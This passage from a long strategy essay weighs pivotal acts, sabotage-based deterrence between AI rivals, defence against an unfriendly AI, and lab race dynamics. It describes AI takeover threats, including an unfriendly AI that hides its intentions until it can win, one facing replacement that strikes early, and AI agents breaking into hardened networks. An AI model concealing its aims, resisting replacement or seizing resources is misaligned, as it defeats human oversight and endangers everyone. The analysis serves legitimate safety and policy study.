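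Herd may exaggerate the danger of nuclear war. Another objection was that eighty years of conflicts of all kinds haven't led to nuclear escalation, so a software attack on a data centre probably wouldn't either. Herd replied that he was worried less about the attack than about the moment other countries realised the United States was taking control of the entire future. That is a good reply. Governments tolerate a lot of hacking because it doesn't threaten their existence, but a successful pivotal act would.

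A more awkward objection is that Herd's claims seem to contradict each other. If whoever attacks first wins, then the winning attack stops all rivals, so stopping them can't be that difficult and the first owner should have been able to do it. Herd answered that the act might be possible but kill many people, and that decent owners would put it off until it would kill even more. This answer resolves the contradiction but changes the argument, since the first owner now fails to act mainly because it won't accept the deaths, rather than because it can't win.

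One reader expected at least two or three years in which AI is as good as people at most tasks but can't improve itself without large clusters of chips or extremely precise factories, both of which are hard to hide. Herd agreed that his scenario can't happen until there are robots about as capable as people, which he expected within ten years. That leaves governments some time to act, though he worried that they would spend it getting used to having AGIs everywhere.

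The chance of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance per year of ordering one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attack is then about 40% over ten years with five owners, and about 63% in the first year with a hundred.

The 1% figure is made up, and nuclear history suggests that deterrence can make the real one lower. At least five countries have had nuclear weapons for the past sixty years. If each had a 1% chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only about 5%. Herd partly accepts the comparison, but he notes that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today and that an attacker with an AGI might expect to survive.

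Because of that expectation, Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In this game, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody did. One reader objected that real conflicts are almost never played once, and that more owners also means a larger coalition against any attacker. Herd agreed that such coalitions work when people need one another, but an owner who expects to win outright may not need anybody. Whether the peaceful owners could beat the attacker anyway depends on how hard defence is, which the next section discusses.

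Herd makes a good case against letting self-improving, obedient AGIs spread without limit, but he hasn't shown that the first owner must act alone. By his own account, a few governments that each had an AGI could survive for a while, and they could use the time to stop the spread together, particularly if they agreed to share the wealth AI produces.

He hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will be frightened enough to declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits. In a longer version he posted in the comments, the government in charge calls for a voluntary moratorium and immediately sabotages other countries' projects. It is hard to see why those countries would go along with this or believe the promise to share.

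### Critch's case against planning one

Critch agrees that humanity may need to change course drastically, but he doesn't want one institution planning to make that change alone. He thinks such a plan would do harm years before anyone had an AI that could carry it out.

Other laboratories that learned of the plan would fear for their property, and perhaps for their staff's safety, and would race to build advanced AI first. Neighbouring institutions would stop trusting the planners and cooperating with them. The project would need employees who were willing to ignore property rights and national borders for the greater good, and one of them might take a copy of the AI and use it to pursue a different idea of the greater good. If the project built a powerful system, its staff would be under pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them.

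Critch also found a gap in the usual argument for a pivotal act. He grants that AGI could kill everyone and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI, but it doesn't follow that the first developer has to stop them. Before it has an AGI, the developer will probably have systems with surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed them possible, and who can then help bring in regulation. Critch does think humanity should have some way to disable runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to prepare it.

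Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. He gives the example of an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet combined with devices that can physically shut down equipment running rogue AIs. Building this would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if many companies and countries each agreed to build and host a part of it. He thinks a process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it doesn't alarm everybody, though he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

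Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Readers also argued that imprecise detectors would either shut down innocent computers all the time or miss the rogue AIs. Makers of precise detectors would have to keep updating them to recognise new kinds of AI, and a rogue AI could attack the detectors through those updates.

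These are serious problems, but they would be just as bad if one company ran the system. Sharing the work at least gives the monitored countries some say in it. Critch also set aside whether his example would make the world safe, so he has no detailed plan that would.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI mainly objected to making the idea of a pivotal act taboo. He distinguished policies that are unlikely to *cause* a disaster from policies that are unlikely to be *followed* by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators prevented harm from faulty tests by restricting testing, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Likewise, a careful AI project that waits for every committee's approval may avoid doing anything terrible itself, while a careless rival kills everyone. Bensinger estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. One of his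 critics gave almost the same figure for planned pivotal acts.

With estimates that low on both sides, it makes sense to study both, and Critch's objection doesn't rule this out. A university or a defence ministry can study how to stop a dangerous project, and who should be allowed to order it, without an AI company hiring people to do so. If a company keeps such a plan secret, its rivals will still be frightened when they find out.

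### Who would have the right to do it

Even a successful pivotal act would give a very small group enormous power over everyone else. Defenders of such acts usually agree that this is bad. They would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, but they don't see one, and they doubt that a committee would do well. They argue that if nobody else will prevent a catastrophe, the task falls to whoever happens to have the AI.

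They also think the group should influence the future as little as possible, ending the immediate danger and then handing the larger decisions to some process that lets people's moral views go on improving. If the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, we might still have slavery, and our descendants may find some of our views just as bad. Some defenders expect the group to behave well because anyone competent enough to align such a powerful AI would probably also be wise enough to give up control of it.

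That last argument is weak. The people who understand alignment may not be the people who give the orders, and someone can own an obedient AI without understanding anything about it. A promise to hand back power is also hard to enforce, since an AI that can shut down every rival laboratory can presumably resist a court order. One of Herd's readers expected that an AI strong enough for a pivotal act could keep its owners in charge of the world indefinitely, and considered this a good reason to support a pause instead. Another thought a milder act might be possible, since preventing others from taking over for the foreseeable future may be much easier than taking over forever. But the owners would have to choose to go no further.

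The argument that somebody has to do it is more persuasive as a response to an emergency than as a plan. Someone alone on a beach with a drowning child should jump in, but a town that expects drownings should hire lifeguards. If a pivotal act might be necessary, people can decide in advance who may authorise it, what evidence is required and when the powers expire. An act within those limits would still be coercive, but it would be much easier to defend than the same act by a company's board.

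### How much time it would buy

People who propose shutting down other projects usually want to gain time. Once nobody else can build a dangerous AI, researchers can work out, without rushing, what goals a permanent, sovereign AI should have. Some people doubt that the pause would last, because a shutdown removes only outside pressure, and the group in charge may have its own reasons to hurry.

In Herd's hopeful scenario, the government that controls the obedient AI realises that if the AI keeps following human orders, somebody ruthless will eventually be in a position to give them. The government therefore has to launch a sovereign AI before that happens. If the chance of a bad takeover from within is 3% per year, the government has only a 54% chance of lasting twenty years.

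A rushed choice could be disastrous even with a perfectly obedient AI and well-meaning people. In one thought experiment, after a shutdown, a worldwide electorate must quickly choose among several goals for the sovereign AI, one of which has a flaw that nobody has noticed. Under that goal, people would live long and happy lives, but the AI would gently persuade them to want fewer descendants and shorter lives, and humanity would die out over a few dozen generations without anyone minding. To avoid this outcome, somebody would have to find the flaw before the vote.

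A short pause is still better than none if another AI would otherwise kill everyone. But a developer can't assume that a pivotal act will leave decades to think, so people should study which goals would be safe to give a sovereign AI before anyone needs the answer.

### What rivals could do beforehand

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that powerful countries wouldn't wait to see what a rival's superintelligence would do to them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expected that if any country tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They called the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because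 both would be destroyed.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended deterrence against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that a country with the only superintelligence might be able to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents, so its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence. Good intentions wouldn't reassure them. Russia, for example, would hardly trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Even allies might worry that the developer would lose control. Sabotage also looks feasible, because frontier data centres are huge and hard to hide, laboratories' security is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

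If this is right, a plan to build one friendly AI and stop everyone else is likely to provoke an attack before the AI is ready. The AI's friendliness wouldn't protect it, because rivals can't verify that it's friendly and might object to what even a friendly AI would do to their projects.

Most critics accept that countries would be tempted to sabotage one another but doubt that the threat would produce a stable peace. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a clear red line that outsiders can monitor and a threat big enough to outweigh the potential gain. Hendrycks suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AIs do AI research with no human help. MIRI answered that AI takes over research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line, and by the time one did it might be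 too late to respond. Later evidence supports this objection, since even METR couldn't say for certain whether Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

MIRI also doubted that sabotage could do more than cause delays. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that the essay describes, the United States and China regularly slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never stopped them.

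*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) notes a related weakness. A country that gives up its project out of fear of sabotage ends up roughly where successful sabotage would have left it, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs *C* and brings a gain *G* if it survives, which it does with probability *s*. Trying is worthwhile on average whenever *sG* is greater than *C*. If a government thinks dominance is worth a hundred times the cost, sabotage has to work at least 99% of the time to deter it. The other side can make the attempt riskier by threatening to attack things other than AI, but that makes war more likely. MIRI adds that less reliable sabotage might still deter cautious leaders, because governments don't like losing huge investments.

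But sabotage doesn't have to be that reliable to ruin a plan for pre-emption, because the plan depends on a lead. If rivals can delay the leader by six months, a six-month lead disappears. The leader could sabotage its rivals too, but then all of them would have been attacked and none would get far ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that MAIM can help even if it only delays a determined country, because protecting a project against sabotage uses up money and effort that would otherwise go into research. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They don't think red lines have to be exact, since nobody knows precisely how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested the limit. They concede that a line as vague as "AGI" wouldn't work. They also think critics blame MAIM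 for dangers that come from the race itself, such as a premature attack based on bad intelligence.

Wildeford disagrees in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and his colleague Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart, and whether governments would have the foresight to respond as the theory predicts. If they are right about the lead, using a friendly AI to stop the others would fail for the same reason as a bid for dominance.

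The nuclear comparison has another limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* says MAIM already describes the current situation, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it works only if the important governments already believe in it. A government unaware of the threat could continue in good faith until its data centres were attacked. The paper also expects any such arrangement to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will make dangerous AI easier to build. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, suggesting that the world may end up relying on threats of sabotage by default, and that governments could make the situation more stable by improving their ability to monitor and interfere with each other's work.

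MIRI would rather move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. Outsiders can detect both more easily than automated research, but a line there would also stop a good deal of useful AI. It would in effect limit AI development through threats rather than through an agreement between countries, which is a separate possibility.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation put less weight on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger partly to the belief that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn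 that rivals may treat some kinds of protection against sabotage as an escalation. Who is right probably depends on what a country is protecting. Backup power and spare chips for ordinary AI services needn't alarm rivals, but a secret, heavily defended project to build the first superintelligence would alarm them, especially if its owners had said they meant to use it to stop everyone else.

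## Whether many friendly systems could contain an unfriendly one

If ordinary defence can deal with a dangerous AI when it appears, nobody needs to use the first advanced AI to stop the others. Societies survive murderers and fraudsters without preventing every one of them, because law-abiding people have far more money, weapons and information than criminals do. If most powerful AIs were friendly, they might handle an unfriendly one in the same way, and it would matter much less which AI came first. An unfriendly AI that appeared later would still mean, strictly speaking, that the prevention goal had failed, but it would face friendly systems much more powerful than itself.

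Using many friendly AIs to contain an unfriendly one is a majoritarian strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, since it needs most powerful AIs to be friendly, but not all. It relies on four premises.

1. Friendly systems and the people they work for hold a large majority of the world's resources, such as computing power, money and weapons.
2. Attacking isn't much cheaper than defending.
3. Defenders can tell unfriendly systems from friendly ones in time.
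4. The friendly systems don't fail together.

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay on the "strategy-stealing assumption" gives an argument that people with friendly AIs should be able to contain an unfriendly one if they control most of the world's resources. Suppose an unfriendly AI controls 1% of those resources, and the other 99% is divided equally among 99 groups of people with friendly AIs. If each group can copy whatever the unfriendly AI does to gain influence, each should do about as well as it does, so the unfriendly AI should end up with about 1% of the influence. The argument is weakest in assuming that the groups would benefit from copying every strategy. An unfriendly AI could release a plague and keep running in its data centres, but a group of people would gain nothing by doing the same.

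### How large the majority has to be

Let *r* be the number of dollars a defender must spend to cancel one dollar of attack. If friendly systems have a share *f* of all resources and both sides spend everything they have, the defence succeeds if *r* is below *f*/(1 − *f*). With 99% of resources, friendly systems can outspend the attacker 99 to 1.

But an AI trying to take over can devote all its resources to the attempt, while everyone else also has to grow food and run hospitals. If the friendly side devotes only a fraction *d* of its resources to defence, the limit on *r* falls to *d* × *f*/(1 − *f*).

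| Share of resources that friendly systems hold | Highest *r* they can withstand if they spend everything on defence | Highest *r* if they spend 5% on defence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 99 | About 5 |
| 99.9% | 999 | About 50 |

Friendly systems that hold 90% of the world's resources and devote 5% of them to defence lose even if defending takes half as many resources as attacking. They would presumably devote more in an emergency, but only if they noticed it. Suppose defending takes five times as many resources as attacking (*r* = 5), and an unfriendly AI starts with 0.01% of the world's resources and doubles its share every month. In less than seven months it reaches 1%, and devoting 5% to defence is no longer enough.

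The value of *r* depends a great deal on how many targets one piece of defensive work protects. An attacker can pick one power station out of a thousand, so if each station needs its own guards, the defender has to guard all thousand. If all the stations run the same control software, one good patch protects all of them.

Hacking, disease, drones and persuasion each have a different *r* too, and an attacker may need to win in only one of these areas. If the defence has an independent 95% chance of holding in each of five areas, it has only about a 77% chance of holding in all five.

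### Cybersecurity in 2026

Software offers the best evidence, because attackers and defenders both already use AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

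*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The conditions favoured the attacker because the models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody responded to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

At $168 a run, an attacker with a million dollars could use AI to make about 6,000 attempts. A defender could run the same attack on its own network first, just as cheaply, but would then also have to fix the holes it found.

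Fixing flaws has been slow, at least in software that volunteers maintain. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings, but only 15 of the fixes, dated from September or later. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

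Those figures make the gap look wider than it is, because Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of the findings to anyone who could fix them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that maintainers had been told of 4,866 flaws they hadn't fixed, so they had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Companies with paid staff seem to fix flaws faster. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual.

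Defenders sometimes have very little time to respond. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, within nine hours of its disclosure, according to Markovic (2026), in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*.

By mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

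As late as 3 November 2026, officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the rise in known flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting old kinds of weakness faster and more cheaply, and their tools were noisy enough to be easy to detect. The agency warned that future tools might be quieter.

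Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One reason is that a hospital can't let a defensive agent crash its servers, whereas an attacker loses nothing if an agent crashes a stranger's.

A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, is more optimistic about what happens next. It compares AI to the automated hacking tools of the 2000s. Those tools alarmed people, but serious defenders soon used them to test their own systems. The commentary predicts that AI tools will expose some organisations before they can respond, and that defenders will then adopt the tools too.

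### Stronger attackers

The NCSC's statement concerns criminals and spies who use AI to find old mistakes, such as a forgotten key. It is a poor guide to a superintelligence that finds unknown weaknesses, which ordinary good practice may not cover. The models that broke into the simulated network were already doing some of this. They designed experiments to test their own hypotheses about its defences, and they built their own tools.

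In this scenario, however, the defenders have superintelligences too, so the relevant value of *r* is the one when both sides are equally able. For software, there is some reason to expect *r* to fall as both sides improve, because a program has a finite number of flaws. Its owners can in principle remove them all, or prove mathematically that the program does what its specification requires, and even a vastly smarter attacker can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. The specification may still be wrong, though, and an AI that can't break the encryption might persuade an administrator to hand over the password. The evidence from 2026 is therefore a better guide to the transition, when most software still has its flaws, than to the eventual balance between attackers and defenders.

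Cyberattacks also differ from a takeover because the victims usually recover. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, has tried to explain why cyberspace has so far been a place of "harm, contestation, but not catastrophe". According to Computer Weekly, part of his explanation is that people can normally use the same advanced code for good as for bad, though he thinks AI puts this in doubt. Recovery surely matters as well, since a company that loses its files can restore a backup and improve its defences. The comparison between unfriendly AIs and criminals also depends on people being able to recover from failures, so it doesn't work if they couldn't recover from even one successful attack.

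### Pathogens

An engineered plague could be an attack of that kind, and defences against disease are much slower than software patches. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators in Britain and the United States didn't authorise any vaccine until that December. Trials and manufacturing caused much of the delay, and smarter designers could shorten only part of it. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days. An outbreak that began with 100 people and doubled every four days would infect more than three billion people in 100 days if nothing slowed it.

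Defenders also have much more work to do than attackers, because a pathogen copies itself, while defenders have to make, ship and inject a dose for every person. *r* could therefore be enormous, and it wouldn't fall towards zero just because both sides became more intelligent.

Defences that work before anyone has identified the pathogen are more promising. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to make dangerous sequences, and building owners can filter the air or disinfect it with ultraviolet light. Equipping most of the world's buildings would take years, so people would have to start long before an unfriendly AI appeared.

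### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has built a general programme on this idea. His 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" proposes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack. His examples include better indoor air, software with proofs of correctness, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He prefers defences that don't need a central authority, because he fears permanent dictatorship as well as unfriendly AI. In the model above, d/acc is meant to lower *r*, while alignment research is meant to raise *f*.

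Buterin later used the idea to criticise the *AI 2027* scenario. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objected that the AI's abilities grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences hardly improve. The criticism is fair, because a world with AI that good at biology should also be getting better at medicine. But the unfriendly AI can choose when to attack, and it would presumably attack before the filters were installed in buildings.

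Some alignment researchers answer that defences like Buterin's might hold against roughly human-level AGI but not against a superintelligence that can devise attacks nobody has prepared for. They expect d/acc to provide months or years of extra time. It could still be well worth having, because alignment researchers and diplomats could use that time.

Critics also argue that cybersecurity and biosecurity are established fields that will adopt AI wherever it helps, so people worried about unfriendly AI can add little. The argument is more convincing for cybersecurity, where companies lose money to hackers every year, than for biosecurity measures such as air filters, because landlords have little commercial reason to prepare for a plague that may never come.

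Buterin doesn't think defensive technology would be enough if superintelligence came very soon. In a follow-up essay in January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

### Recognising an unfriendly system

Police identify most criminals by their crimes, but an unfriendly AI that expects to lose has good reason not to commit any until it can win. Until then, it may look just like a friendly one. Some unfriendly AIs might act earlier. A model that a company plans to replace within months may not get a later chance, and a clumsy early attempt would show defenders what to look for.

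Even when defenders suspect that a system is unfriendly, the law may prevent them from stopping it. A law-abiding AI can't break into other people's servers, whereas an unfriendly one can steal money and computing power. Obeying the law gives defenders some advantages, such as public trust and help from the authorities. But the police generally need evidence of a crime, and they have no powers abroad. If an AI gained influence entirely through legal purchases and persuasion, or its owner wanted it to take over, the police might have no grounds to act.

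### Friendly systems that fail together

A large friendly majority can also disappear quickly if most of it consists of copies of one model. Suppose friendly systems hold 99% of resources, but 60% of that share belongs to copies of a model with a flaw that lets an attacker take control of all of them. If the attacker exploits the flaw, the friendly share drops to about 40%, and the attacker has the rest.

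Copies can fail together even if nobody attacks them. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on the same model received the same traffic warning and kept avoiding a road that was less crowded. The paper attributes this to similar decision rules combined with shared information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which variety helped. Groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. With one model, Sol, they completed 5.12 on average when all nine saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. A warning about an unfriendly AI would also reach many copies at once, and they might all misjudge it in the same way.

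Agents that are safe individually can also be less safe as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap for that model was only 3 points on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

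Much of the gap on the sepsis task was due to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a problem they found, because it was outside their assigned part. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. This is evidence against the idea that many AIs will keep one another safe simply by watching one another, although these agents were colleagues on a software project and none was hostile.

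AIs that work for different owners have even more trouble coordinating. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. When groups of researchers had to share a limited computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30%. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. A defence that counts on 99% of the world's resources would be far weaker if most of the systems holding them behaved like this in an emergency.

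Both groups of researchers found that putting one agent in charge helped. On the sepsis task, a designated safety lead combined with a written safety specification brought teams back to the level of single agents, and a team lead improved the Claude teams' results at every size when they shared a computing budget. A company can easily arrange this, but it is harder between organisations that don't answer to one another, even in one country. The NCSC is planning a national network of defensive agents called Cyber Shield, but each organisation would keep control of its own agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Before an unfriendly AI appeared, rival governments would have to agree on who could give orders to their own AIs.

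## Whether it matters who builds the first system

If many friendly systems couldn't contain an unfriendly one, it would matter a lot whether the first advanced AI was friendly, and so perhaps who built it. The founders of some leading AI companies used this reasoning to justify building AI themselves.

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever any one group of people does.
2. Careful developers are more likely than careless ones to make it friendly.
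3. So careful developers should be building it too, preferably at the front.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. A careful developer who joins the race may make the others hurry, which could do more harm than its care does good. Acting on the argument also helps make its first premise true. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to have AGI to itself, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly over safety. Each new company attracted more money to the field and gave the existing ones another rival.

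### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that kept this promise would care more about whether the first system was friendly than about building that system itself.

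The promise was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, but the company left it out of the principles it published in April (Euronews, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. The only remedy he saw was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. OpenAI had already dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

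The promise left OpenAI to judge which projects were careful enough and close enough to AGI. It may also no longer apply, since no other project can reach AGI first if OpenAI's president was right that the company's own model began the AGI era in September 2026.

Anthropic's case depends less on finishing first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the strategy a "race to the top" and denies that it means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to show that safety measures are practical, publish its methods, and attract staff and customers because of them, so that competitors copy it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes that Anthropic can in this way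 make the total risk lower than if the company didn't exist.

Access to the latest models is another reason to be near the front. *The Checklist*, an older essay on what safety work at Anthropic should achieve, treats staying close to the frontier as perhaps the top priority for the early period, because much of that work is impossible without frontier technology.

Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. For a while, Anthropic had a promise meant to limit this acceleration. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

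Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026, and the new version (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't contain that promise. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers "would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive was blunter in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic had revised it three more times by the end of May.

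Anthropic's reason was again the argument for careful developers. A company that thinks the world is safer with it in the lead has a reason to drop any promise that might make it fall behind, so its promises are harder to trust even if it is sincere. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises.

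Anthropic has since made new but much smaller commitments. It gave outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. In late November 2026 it also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, a delay that could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, found this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

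### When one more developer lowers the risk

Suppose the first advanced AI has a 50% chance of being unfriendly if a careful developer stays out of the race. If that developer joins, it has a 50% chance of finishing first, and its system has a 30% chance of being unfriendly. But its rivals hurry in response, which raises the chance that a system of theirs would be unfriendly from 50% to 60%. The total risk is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60%, or 45%, so joining reduces the risk slightly.

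If the rivals' risk rises to 70% instead, the total is 50%, the same as if the careful developer had not joined the race. Above 70%, by joining, it makes the world more dangerous, even though it is much more careful than its rivals.

The other two assumptions also have break-even points. If the rivals' risk is 60%, joining stops helping when the developer's own risk is above 40%, or when its chance of finishing first is below one in three. A developer who believed its risk was 30% when it was really 45% would raise the total risk to 52.5% while thinking it was helping. This mistake is likely, because people who overestimate how careful they are are more likely to start AI companies for the sake of safety.

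Amodei would object that the example gets the effect on rivals backwards, because in a race to the top a careful developer makes them safer. If the rivals adopt its methods and their risk falls to 45%, the total is 37.5%. The developer would help even if it never finished first, since the total would then be 45%. So the case for Anthropic depends on whether it puts more pressure on its competitors to hurry or to be careful.

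The example also leaves out timing. A strong new competitor may bring the first advanced AI forward by a year or two. Everyone, including the careful developer, would then have less time to learn how to make it friendly. In that case, the 30% would have been lower without the new competitor.

### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pressure to hurry. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

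- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's ability, a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than corner-cutting.
- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. With probability *s* the AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody.

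Each team then picks the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others do. Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But the cut also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With five teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

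Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows only its own ability, and if every team knows the ability of all the teams. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
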